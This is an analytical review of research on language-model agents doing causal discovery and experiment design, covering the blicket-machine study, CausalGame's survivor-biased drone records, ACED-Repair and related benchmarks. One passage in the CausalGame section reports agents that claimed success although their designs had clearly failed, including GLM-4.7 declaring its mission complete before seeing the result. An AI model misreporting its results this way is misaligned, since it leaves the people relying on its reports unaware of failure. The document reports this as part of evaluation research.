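Calculating information gain helps only if the list of hypotheses includes the truth. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested agents on machines that behaved in ways the agents' instructions did not mention. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and were told about the "any" and "all" rules in advance. On the standard machine, they answered correctly every time under both rules, so the bias towards "any" is not inevitable, though naming the rules may have helped.

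In the harder version, the machine had five objects and started with an "all" rule for two of them. After the machine had lit up a certain number of times, the rule changed without warning to an "all" rule for the other three. Alderete and colleagues compared the model alone with two kinds of scaffolding, which is software that guides an agent. One was a written plan for the agent to test single objects, then test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and check its answer. The other was a set of monitors that used a smaller model to look for signs that the agent's assumptions had failed. If a monitor detected a rule change, it alerted the agent and added a new stage to the plan.

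| Agent | Correct in all 50 runs | Correct in runs with evidence of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| With the plan | 68% | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| With the plan and monitors | 90% | 41 of 43 (95%) |

The last column leaves out runs in which the agent answered before the rule changed, or just afterwards without running another test. Alderete and colleagues use it as their main measure and conclude that the plan improves reasoning, while the monitors keep the agent from stopping too soon. But they adopted the measure after seeing earlier results, and the agent's behavior determines which runs it includes, so it is open to selection bias. Over all 50 runs, the plan alone did not improve results. Agents that followed it usually triggered the change, then often submitted the old rule without testing again.

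When the model alone failed after seeing the new evidence, it always named all five objects as blickets. It could have corrected this by starting with all five on the machine, then taking each one off and putting it back before moving to the next. The machine would have gone dark only when one of the three blickets was removed, and this would have taken ten of the 75 actions allowed.

The researchers had written the idea that a rule might change into the monitors, and Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their agents selected from prepared ideas instead of forming new ones. Prepared ideas were not always enough to solve the problems. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, a monitor usually detected that the machine was unreliable, but accuracy stayed between 73% and 77% with or without scaffolding. When the order of the objects mattered, the full system solved 30%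 of the problems and the model alone solved 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Newer models and calculated choices

Newer models choose experiments fairly well, but programs that calculate information gain can still do better. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro identified hidden mechanisms more often than either Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing the next trial, or a design that spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions. It did worse than a program that estimated the information gain of each experiment, although that program could also simulate outcomes and repeatedly fit the candidate mechanisms.

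*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared ways of selecting biological experiments. Methods that maximized expected information gain extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that chose by prompting alone, though the two approaches tied on one dataset. One of these methods used a language model to simulate the outcomes of experiments before choosing. It needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection to reach the same confidence in the right conclusion, but it only slightly outperformed Anthropic's Opus 5 choosing without any such calculation, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

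## CausalGame: designing drones from the records of survivors

An agent at the blicket machine starts with no earlier data and sees the result of every test. Scientists more often start from records that someone else collected, which may be missing some cases. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can overcome misleading records when they can also run experiments.

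The agent designs drones to fly through a hostile canyon. It decides how much armour, from 0 to 50, to put on each of seven components: the engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. In most scenarios it starts with records of earlier flights. According to CausalGame's *Documentation*, it can then launch 200 drones of its own in up to ten batches. It learns how many survive, but it can inspect the damage only on drones that return. Finally, it writes an explanation and submits one design, which the program tests on 1,000 drones. In 13 of the 14 scenarios, the agent needs a survival rate of 75% to win.

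### Survivors with broken antennas

In six of the scenarios, a working antenna emits a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Suppose 100 drones fly with working antennas and 40 survive, while 100 fly with broken antennas and 80 survive. Armour that kept every antenna working would lower the survival rate from 60% to 40%, while breaking every antenna would raise it to 80%. But an engineer who saw only the survivors might conclude that antennas take a lot of damage and need more armour, because two thirds of the 120 survivors have broken ones.

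The records have selection bias because they include only drones that survived. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university that led the project, compares this to a wartime mistake. Analysts were tempted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back.

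The survivors' records do not even show whether antenna damage helps or harms, because the two situations in the table would leave exactly the same survivors.

| Effect of a broken antenna | Survivors with working antennas | Survivors with broken antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 40 of 100 launched (40%) | 80 of 100 launched (80%) |
| Harms | 40 of 50 launched (80%) | 80 of 200 launched (40%) |

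In the second situation, the engineer would be right to add armour. An agent that launches its own drones can find out which situation it is in, because it knows how many took off with each design. It can't tell which of the lost drones had broken antennas, but it can still measure the armour's effect by comparing survival between batches with and without antenna armour.

In the game, storms hit about 80% of flights. The antenna starts with 50 points of health, and each unit of armour absorbs 3.5 points of storm damage, up to 80% of the total. Suppose a storm would do 60 points of damage. Without armour, the antenna breaks, and the chance of detection drops to less than a third of its baseline. With 10 units of armour, the antenna keeps 25 points of health, and the chance of detection rises 37.5 percentage points above the baseline. The best setting is therefore no antenna armour. Chen and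 colleagues calculate that about 82% of drones survive with this setting.

The documentation describes the trap slightly differently, as a correlation in the records between more antenna armour and better survival. Records of survivors alone cannot contain that correlation, because every drone in them survived. Armour can still appear to work if most of the survivors carried a lot of it.

### Altitude and interference

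Seven other scenarios are modelled on William Farr's studies of cholera in London in the 1850s. Farr found that death rates fell as elevation rose and concluded that altitude protected people, when the real cause was contaminated water in the lower districts. In the game, low-flying drones fail more often, so an agent may spend its armour on the engine to help them fly higher. But a hidden mission zone determines both a drone's altitude and the electromagnetic interference it meets, and the interference causes the failures:

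altitude ← zone → interference → failure

Altitude predicts failure well, but changing it would not change the interference. A shield and a signal filter together reduce the interference. The shield is an eighth component in these scenarios, and the filter is one of five optional modules in most of them. Each unit of shield armour blocks 1.5% of the interference and the filter blocks 55%, up to a combined 95%. The chance of failure is 1.5 times the amount by which the remaining interference exceeds 0.1.

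If the interference is 0.8, an unprotected drone is certain to fail. With 25 units of shield armour, 0.5 of the interference remains and the chance of failure is 60%. With the filter alone, 0.36 remains and the chance is 39%. With both, 0.06 remains and the interference causes no failures.

The agent can discover this without measuring the interference. The game assigns zones without regard to a drone's design, so comparing batches with different modules is a randomized experiment, and the hidden zone cannot bias the result.

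### Scores and what was achievable

Leaked scenario labels inflated the scores of some early runs, and Chen and colleagues removed them before collecting the final results. They tested 30 models, with three runs per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, compared with calculated optima of 78% to 85%.

Some very simple programs did as well as the weakest agents. The weakest agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, averaged 49.5%. Submitting the starting design unchanged averaged 49.0%, choosing the armour at random averaged 52.0%, and putting maximum armour on everything averaged 52.7%. When a program launched ten random batches and a language model chose a design from the results, the average was 57.5%.

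The overall average combines very different results.

| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of 30 models | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna trap (6) | 79.0% | 72.0% | 75% |
| Deployment-zone trap (6) | 69.9% | 63.2% | 75% |
| Deployment-zone trap, conditions change (1) | 31.2% | 32.7% | 75% |
| Weather (1) | 27.3% | 25.3% | 55% |

On the antenna trap, the best model came within a few points of the calculated optimum. Claude Opus 4.5's average was above the winning threshold in five of the 14 scenarios, contrary to the claim on the project's web page that all the models stayed below the threshold in every scenario.

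Every model did badly in the last two rows, where conditions change between the trial flights and the final test. In the weather scenario, storms hit 70% of the trial flights but only 30% of the final ones, and the effect of antenna armour reverses with the weather. The published instructions include no warning that conditions will change, so an agent in CausalGame has to guess, unlike the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorems. A design that did best in the agent's experiments can then fail for reasons those experiments could not reveal.

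These two scenarios lower the averages a good deal. An agent that reached the calculated optimum in the other twelve and matched the average model in these two would score 73.6% overall, which is still below the 75% that MBZUAI compares the models' averages with.

The calculated optima are not strict upper limits either. On one version of the antenna trap, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6%.

Thoughtless designs can also win some scenarios. The program that put maximum armour on everything passed the threshold in four of the six ordinary deployment-zone scenarios, with about 78% survival. This is probably because, under the formula, a shield with 50 units of armour blocks 75% of the interference. In the example above, the chance of failure would be only 15%, even without the filter. The agents would often have done better with this design than with the ones they chose after experimenting.

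More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at the high setting and 65.4% at the highest. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 58.7% without extended reasoning and 59.1% with it. Each average covers 42 runs, and scores varied widely between runs, so gaps of this size could easily be chance and a small benefit remains possible.

The agent's framework seems to matter more. Five models averaged 60.5% when they alternated between reasoning and calling tools, and 67.4% in OpenCode, a coding framework in which they could also keep files and write their own analysis programs.

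### How biased records mislead an agent that can experiment

Chen and colleagues ran both traps with three kinds of starting records. The table gives the average survival rate for all 30 models.

| Starting records | Antenna trap | Deployment-zone trap |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| None | 71.3% | 64.3% |
| Balanced | 74.3% | 70.8% |

Replacing the biased records with balanced ones raised survival by an average of 8.7 points. The agents also did about 4 points better with no records than with the biased ones. Since they could launch the same number of drones in each case, the biased records must have led them to run less useful experiments or to misread the results.

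When the models instead had to choose a design in a single turn by writing code, balanced records helped by 7.2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents are more sensitive to bias because biased records lead to biased trials, whose results reinforce the original mistake. The difference between 8.7 and 7.2 points is too small to establish this. The results without records fit the explanation better, because in single-turn mode removing the biased records made almost no difference on the antenna trap and helped by less than 2 points on the deployment-zone trap.

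Two sessions on the project's web page show how agents can choose experiments well or badly. Both agents started with records of surviving drones that had 20 or 25 units of antenna armour. One agent suspected that the records were biased and flew the default design again as a control. Only 40% of the drones survived. It then tried a design without antenna armour, saw 85% survive, and submitted a similar design. With that design, 926 of the 1,000 drones survived.

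The other agent assumed that antenna armour protected the drones and never tried fewer than 20 units, a test that could have refuted the assumption. Its best batch had 40 units of armour and a survival rate of 60%, so it submitted that design, and 344 of the 1,000 drones survived. The two agents played different versions of the trap, so their scores are not directly comparable.

That experiment needs few drones. If survival is 40% with armour and 82% without it, two batches of 20 will usually reveal the difference, which is about three standard errors. The agent would have 160 drones left.

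Some agents ran the right experiment but misread the result. In another version of the antenna trap, the recorded drones had only 5 units of antenna armour, which is close to the best setting. A program that submitted this starting design unchanged won every time. MiMo-V2-Flash inferred that the antennas needed more protection because enemies had hit drones only in light winds. It raised the antenna armour to 15 units, and only 9 of 20 drones survived. It then added armour to the camera and gun, and 12 of 30 survived. It submitted a design with 10 units on the antenna and got 53.2%.

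Other agents found a good setting and abandoned it. In 9.7% of 504 antenna-trap sessions, the agent tried 5 or fewer units of antenna armour but submitted 10 or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 saw 70% survival with 5 units and still submitted 10. Small batches probably explain some of these reversals. With 20 drones, the standard error of a survival rate is about 10 points, so a worse design can easily look better in one batch. An agent could reduce this risk by using more of its 200 drones to retest its two best designs.

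Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure that in 74.4% of these sessions the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration, because an agent with ten batches and seven components has good reason to leave most components alone while it varies the antenna. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents buy observations and interventions to find the direct causes of an outcome. The paper reports the opposite fault. With a larger budget, its agents tested more candidate causes, but they never held the others fixed while testing one.

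### Explanations and lucky designs

Language models also graded each agent's session out of 16 points, with 11 for causal reasoning. An agent earned those 11 points by naming the true mechanism, explaining why the misleading correlation wasn't causal, and giving a detailed, testable account. On each of these criteria, 87% to 92% of sessions scored zero and only 5% to 7% got full marks.

These grades probably understate what the agents understood. The graders saw only a summary of the agent's actions and its final reflection, and were instructed to give no credit if the evidence was insufficient. An agent that worked out the mechanism but did not write it down would get no credit. The paper prints the grades for three sessions, and in one of them the grader gave zero for causal reasoning because it had not received the description of the true mechanism. If that happened often, many of the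 zeros are weak evidence about the agents' causal reasoning.

The three grading models also agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, at 0.61 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of zeros, which leaves little variation for the graders to agree about. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't make the few positive grades more reliable. Chen and colleagues also classify 68% of agent sessions as "no engagement", meaning the agent neither ran meaningful experiments nor identified a mechanism. But only 29% of sessions got no credit for experimental evidence, so the label can't be literally true of every session that received it.

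A high survival rate is not good evidence of understanding either. Only two sessions in the deployment-zone scenarios came close to the optimum, and both scored zero on causal reasoning. The agents had apparently found their designs by trial and error.

Trial and error can still produce causal knowledge. An agent that compares batches with and without antenna armour has measured the effect of an intervention, just as the Women's Health Initiative did without explaining how hormones act on the heart. Knowing the mechanism matters when conditions change. In a canyon without storms, an unarmoured antenna would keep working and reveal the drone. An agent that knew only that less armour had worked before would not expect this.

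Chen and colleagues argue that causal reasoning also protects agents from trusting lucky batches. They looked at sessions in which 75% to 85% of the trial drones survived. When the agent had earned credit on all the causal criteria, survival averaged 3.0 percentage points higher in the final test than in the trials. In the other sessions, it averaged 4.5 points lower.

But this comparison is observational, and the same pattern would appear even if writing a good explanation had no effect on the choice of design. Agents that identify the mechanism usually also find the best design. If a design's true survival rate is 82%, a trial result of 78% will tend to be followed by a higher one. A design with a true rate of 70% needed luck to reach 78%, so its next result will tend to be lower.

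The agents' own reports of success are unreliable too. Chen and colleagues found that in 39 of roughly 2,500 sessions, an agent reported success although its design had fallen clearly short. GLM-4.7 reported its mission complete before seeing the final result, which was 50.1%. Anyone relying on the agent's report in those sessions would have had no warning of the failure.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain, with only three runs per scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes first with 70.9% on CausalGame's *Leaderboard*, which shows an earlier set of results, but is tied for tenth with 64.6% in the paper.

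### Results since July 2026

The same model did much better in a later test. In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro into a framework that keeps a list of causal hypotheses, the evidence for each, and the likely effects of possible actions. A separate program works out which hypotheses can be true together, given the data, and suggests observations that would distinguish between the remaining combinations. The agent revises its hypotheses as results come in.

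With this framework, the model won all its runs in both trap scenarios. Its average survival rate was also higher than in OpenCode or in the simpler framework that alternates reasoning and tool calls. Survival fell when Wu and Lu removed the parts that handle causal hypotheses, even when the agent kept its tools for causal calculations.

They tested only three scenarios, three times each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The framework also prompts the agent to look for competing causal explanations, much as Alderete and colleagues' monitors prompted their agents to watch for a change of rule. Even so, the result is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro's earlier failures on these traps did not reflect a fixed limit of the model.

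Nobody appears to have published CausalGame scores for the strongest models released since July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of them scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the framework, on a test in which agents have to work out how new environments behave by acting in them. GPT-6 Astra might therefore do much better on CausalGame than the 30 models Chen and colleagues tested, but the ARC-AGI-3 result does not show how it would treat records that leave out the failures. Among those 30 models, CausalGame scores had correlations below 0.35 with most other benchmarks.

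## ACED-Repair: finding and fixing the cause of a failing system

In CausalGame, the agent had seven main components to adjust and 200 drones to test them on. People who troubleshoot a factory or a hospital ward usually have more possible causes to consider and fewer chances to try things. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, simulate this problem in a test called ACED-Repair. (They are a different group from the one that built CausalGame.)

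A production system has lost output, and the agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns to recommend a fix. It can set about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. Each turn, it can record 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units, run Python on the data it has collected, or submit its answer.

A few of the controls are levers, which act on the hidden cause of the loss. Others relieve the symptoms without removing the cause, do harm, or do nothing. The controls have realistic names and units, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so an agent can't identify the levers from what it has read about greenhouses or fermentation tanks.

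In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, far below its best setting of 25.6. The resulting micronutrient shortage, which the agent cannot observe, damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Leaf necrosis is a marker, a measurable sign of the shortage. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys, which correlate with yield only because the planting date affects both them and yield. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

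### How the fix and the explanation are graded

The program grades a recommended fix, a, on a true objective that the agent never observes. The agent sees only a reported outcome, which usually tracks the objective. Let U(a) be the average of the true objective under the fix, U(∅) its average if nobody changes anything, and U(a*) its average under the best fix that the program's own search found. The benefit recovered is

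B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))).

Doing nothing or making things worse scores 0, and the best known fix scores 1. A fix passes if its score, B, is at least 0.9. If the average yield were 690 without a fix and 1,040 with the best one, a passing fix would have to raise it to at least 1,005. A fix that adjusts the right control can therefore still fail if the dose is wrong. If the loss in yield were proportional to the distance from the best irrigation setting, 25.6 pulses, a passing fix would have to be within about 1.35 pulses of it.

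The agent also submits a causal account, which names a marker, lists the decoys and states whether raising each lever helps or harms. The program averages the scores for these items, and the account passes at 0.8 or above. The decoy score is the number of decoys in both the agent's list and the true list, divided by the number in either. With one lever and two decoys, an agent that gets everything else right but names only one decoy scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and passes. If it also lists a false decoy, it scores 0.78 and fails.

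### Nine ways a correlation can mislead

Each simulated system has one of nine causal structures, chosen so that someone who picks a fix from correlations without testing it will usually fail. The full test has 60 systems with each structure. The table gives the fix rate, the share of systems for which the agent's fix passed.

| Structure | What misleads | What works | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
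|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable correlates with output only through a common cause | Change the setting upstream | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units, like CausalGame's survivor records | Compare experimental batches | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the lever against the correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
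| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | Find that setting and its dose | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control changes the reported outcome but not the true objective | Ignore that control | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Output peaks at an intermediate dose | Test doses on both sides of the peak | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | The loss comes from two unrelated faults | Correct each of them | 2% | 6% | 0% |
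| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Set them together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment that helps some units harms the rest | Treat by subgroup, and fix a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Opus ran on all 540 systems. The two GPT models ran three times on a smaller set with six systems of each kind, so each of their figures comes from only 18 runs.

Confounded reversal is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that growers give more of a supplement, X, to plants with a more severe hidden disease, H. The supplement raises the yield, Y, but the disease lowers it by more:

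X := H + U

Y := X − 3H + V

H, U and V are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of X is 2, and its covariance with Y is 2 − 3 = −1, so a regression of Y on X has a slope of −0.5. In the records, plants that receive more of the supplement yield less. An agent that trusted this correlation would cut the supplement, and each unit it cut would lower the yield by 1.

One experiment can reveal the mistake. If one batch of 400 plants gets one unit more than another, regardless of disease, its average yield should be 1 higher, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors.

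Doctors create the same pattern when they give more treatment to patients with a worse prognosis. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* explains that this can make an effective drug look useless or harmful. *Association is not causation* (Rush, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of heart failure drugs with observational studies of them. Trials had shown that mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists reduce deaths among patients whose hearts pump weakly. Of 12 observational studies of such patients, one found a benefit, ten found no clear effect and one found harm.

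The bias can also run the other way. Statins did not reduce deaths in the heart failure trials, but 25 of 29 observational estimates suggested they did. An analyst therefore cannot correct the records just by assuming they make treatments look worse than they are.

### Finding a fix and explaining it

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on the smaller set of 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra had the highest fix rate, 53%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 44% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 38%. The acceptance rate, which requires both the fix and the causal account to pass, was 43% for Astra, 32% for Sol and 17% for Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%.

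These figures are averages over three runs for the top three models, and single runs vary a lot. Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% across its three runs on the same systems, so its ranking against Astra is uncertain. The gap between those two and Opus is more reliable, because Opus's best run was 19%, below Sol's worst.

The program can grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of systems on which an agent reached each point in its first run.

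| Point reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 67% | 57% | 15% | 55% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 59% | 54% | 13% | 49% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 20% |
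| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Sol recommended working fixes more often than it ran them, so it must sometimes have submitted a combination or dose it had not tested.

The models fail at different points. Llama 4 Maverick rarely tests a lever in isolation. Opus does so in 59% of cases, but often doesn't move the lever in the direction that helps. The GPT models almost always find a lever and move it the right way, but then choose the wrong dose or leave out a second control. In the greenhouse, an agent that raised irrigation to 18 pulses would see the yield improve, but if the loss were proportional to the distance from the best setting, it would recover only 44% of the possible benefit.

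Once agents have run a working fix, they recommend it 95% of the time. However, only 55% of the working fixes come with a correct causal explanation, and the drop is largest for the Claude models.

The trace shows where an investigation stopped, but not why. An agent that changed three levers at once gets no credit for testing one alone, even if it drew the right conclusion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further controlled experiments to tell whether a failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or the search.

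### Two causes, or two kinds of unit

No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes. If one cause accounts for 60% of the lost output and another for 40%, an agent that fixes only the larger one will see a big improvement but get a benefit score of only 0.6. To pass, it has to keep the first fix in place and look for the other cause. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both.

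A simple comparison of averages also fails when the units have hidden subtypes. If a treatment raises output by 10 in half the units and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average does not change. The agent has to divide the units by the right marker and compare treated with untreated units in each group. Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy for three of the 540 systems, but each time it omitted the fix for the other cause.

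Synergy pairs are different because some models can handle them. Astra fixed 61% of the systems with synergy pairs and Sol fixed 50%, while Opus fixed 3%. If two controls each add 5 units of output alone but 100 together, testing one at a time makes both look almost useless, so the advice to change one thing at a time can mislead an agent that never tries combinations.

It's unclear how much of the failure on two causes and subtypes comes from poor reasoning. The program confirmed that a working fix exists for every system, but its search could evaluate far more combinations than an agent can with 15 experiments. The simple procedures that Chen and colleagues tested with the same budget did not solve these systems either.

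### Memory and the number of experiments

Under the standard rules, an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn. It can analyze the stored data with code, but it has to remember to do so. Chen and colleagues also gave five models the full conversation history instead. Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Opus's fix rate rose from 39% to 52%, but its acceptance rate hardly changed. Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change on either measure.

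For Astra, the statistical test gave p = 0.02, which would normally be fairly good evidence. But the same test gave p = 0.003 for the difference in acceptance between two of Sol's runs under identical rules, so it may understate how much the results vary by chance. Still, Astra with full history beat all three of its standard runs on both measures, so some of its failures probably came from losing track of evidence it already had.

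Only Opus was tested with different numbers of experiments. With 15 experiments, its acceptance rate was 17% and its fix rate was 39%. These rates rose to 30% and 48% with 30 experiments, and fell to 13% and 26% with eight. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but all are in the expected direction.

### Ranking by correlation, then testing

A simple procedure did about as well as the best agent. It records one batch of units as they currently run, ranks every setting by its correlation with the outcome, and tests the top three by raising and lowering each one. It then uses its remaining experiments to search for the best dose of the one or two that worked best.

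| Method, with 15 experiments | Fix rate on the 54 systems |
|---|---|
| Random controls and doses | 13% |
| Causal discovery algorithm, then tests | 46% |
| Rank by correlation, then tests | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra, average of three runs | 53% |

The comparison with Opus is more reliable because it covers all 540 systems. The correlation procedure fixed 52.8% of them and Opus fixed 36.5%, a difference of more than five standard errors. The procedure fixed none of the systems with competing causes or hidden subtypes, so it must have fixed about 68% of the rest.

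The procedure starts from the kind of correlation that each structure was designed to make misleading, but it uses correlations only to decide what to test. The statistician George Box wrote in 1966 that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, you have to interfere with it (quoted in the University of St Andrews' *George Box*). This result is consistent with that view, because the procedure interferes with the system and chooses its fix based on what happens.

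In the supplement example, the correlation between X and Y is about −0.29. The sign is wrong, but the correlation is strong enough to suggest testing the supplement. Testing it in both directions, as the procedure does, would then show that more of it helps. Testing all 25 controls this way would take 50 experiments, while testing three takes six and leaves enough experiments to look for the right dose.

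Correlations can also be a poor guide to what to test. If the disease lowered the yield by 2 per unit of severity instead of 3, the supplement's benefit and the confounding would cancel, and the procedure would probably never test the supplement. An agent with biological reasons to suspect the supplement matters could still test it, but ACED-Repair assigns causal roles at random, so such knowledge doesn't help there. In a real greenhouse, it might give an agent an advantage over the procedure.

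The procedure has other advantages over the agents here. It keeps all its data in memory, and its designers knew what kinds of problems it would face. With full history, Astra fixed 65% of the systems, compared with the procedure's 51%, although that figure comes from a single run. The procedure also does poorly at explaining the cause, which is required for a repair to be accepted.

Medical evidence gives a rough idea of how good such leads are outside simulations. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (Hong, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) compared 74 pairs of pooled estimates, one from observational studies and one from randomized trials. The two did not differ significantly in 79.7% of the pairs, but 43.2% differed by a large factor, so the lack of significant differences partly reflects imprecise estimates. In 17.6%, the estimates differed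 significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Observational results could reasonably be used to choose which drugs to put into a trial, but choosing a treatment from them alone would sometimes do harm.

### When the question names the effect

Chen and colleagues built a second test, ACED-Query, in which they give the agent a question to investigate about a simulated system with 10 to 30 variables. The agent has four turns to request data and answer. Some questions are only about whether one variable affects another. Nine of the 17 models tested got at least 96% of the simplest group of questions right with at least one agent design.

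The harder questions require the agent to identify all the causes or effects of a variable, or to make a decision. In one, the agent must choose a change to a screening programme that detects disorders earlier without increasing the burden of false positives. The right choice, an expanded metabolic panel, raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged. The next table compares each model's best score on these harder questions with its acceptance rate on ACED-Repair.

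| Model | ACED-Query, harder questions | ACED-Repair, acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 32% |

Gemini's results fit the idea that using evidence is easier than knowing which evidence to seek. The GPT models' results fit it less well, because they did best on the open-ended problem and worse than the others when the question was specified. The interface may be part of the reason, since Astra scored 77% when it could write code in a single loop and 41% under a design that split the work into separate stages. The two tests also differ in that ACED-Query has no hidden variables and no doses to tune, so the gap between the scores does not measure only the difficulty of choosing experiments.

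A cleaner method is to hold the analysis fixed and change only the experiments. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) does this with a program that interprets results almost perfectly. When the program ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order, it solved at least 98% of problems about telling candidate mechanisms apart, but only 2% to 28% of problems about finding a hidden rule. Choosing experiments well is therefore hardly necessary for the first kind of problem but essential for the second. ACED-Repair seems closer to the second kind, given the gap in results between random experiments and those chosen by correlation.

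Researchers can also supply the evidence, as they did with the blicket machine. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the direct causes of an outcome. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given results from experiments that varied one candidate while holding the others fixed, but in 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other variables respond. The latter experiments measured total effects, which can be converted into direct effects in a linear system, as Han and colleagues did for genes. Claude may therefore have had enough evidence to find the right causes in some of the six systems where it failed.

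The benchmark's designers attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify in linear systems to experimental design. But they classify each error by the earliest step that went wrong, so if an agent never tested a candidate, they count a design error even if the agent also misread its results. They also found that in 80% of the linear runs with stored observational data, the agent already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the necessary calculation. In these systems, where the agent can observe every variable, some of the apparent failures to gather evidence are therefore failures to analyze existing data.

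Instructions can supply part of the missing skill. Three models that never ran controlled experiments, in which other variables are held fixed, on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per system when the prompt included a five-step procedure. They found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments without instructions, reached 100%. The designers conclude that instructions can give a model the behavior but not the capability. That seems too strong, because two other models that run controlled experiments without instructions reached only 60% and 53%, lower scores than two of the three instructed models achieved.

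## Language models and statistical algorithms, as rivals and as partners

In ACED-Repair, a simple procedure fixed about as many systems as the best agent. Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* is a similar contest in which the task is to recover the causal graph, and a simple procedure beat both language models they tested. Other researchers have split the work between a language model and a statistical program, but they disagree about which part to trust the language model with.

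### PC against two language models

Each system in the benchmark has four to seven variables, linear equations, Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. The agent starts with 15 to 50 observations. It can then run hard interventions on one variable at a time, with 10 to 25 measurements from each intervention. The intervention budget is the smallest number that would determine every causal direction that observational data cannot, plus at most two more.

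The simple procedure first runs PC on the observations, which leaves some lines without a direction. It picks the variable with the most undirected lines and sets it 3 units above its recorded average. If the average of a variable at the other end of one of these lines shifts by more than 0.5, the procedure draws the arrow towards that variable. Otherwise it draws the arrow the other way. It then moves on to the next variable.

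In the X, Y and Z example, PC returns X — Y — Z, so the procedure sets Y to 3. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, the average of Z rises by 1.5 while the average of X stays near 0, so the procedure gets both arrows right.

The table gives averages over six levels of difficulty, with eight systems at each. The language models worked from the raw numbers.

| Method | Interventions | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 | Structural Hamming distance |
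|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | No | 82.6% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 6.25 |
| PC, then the simple rule | Yes | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 38.9% | 34.5% | 36.1% | 7.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 74.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% | 9.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graphs | No | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |

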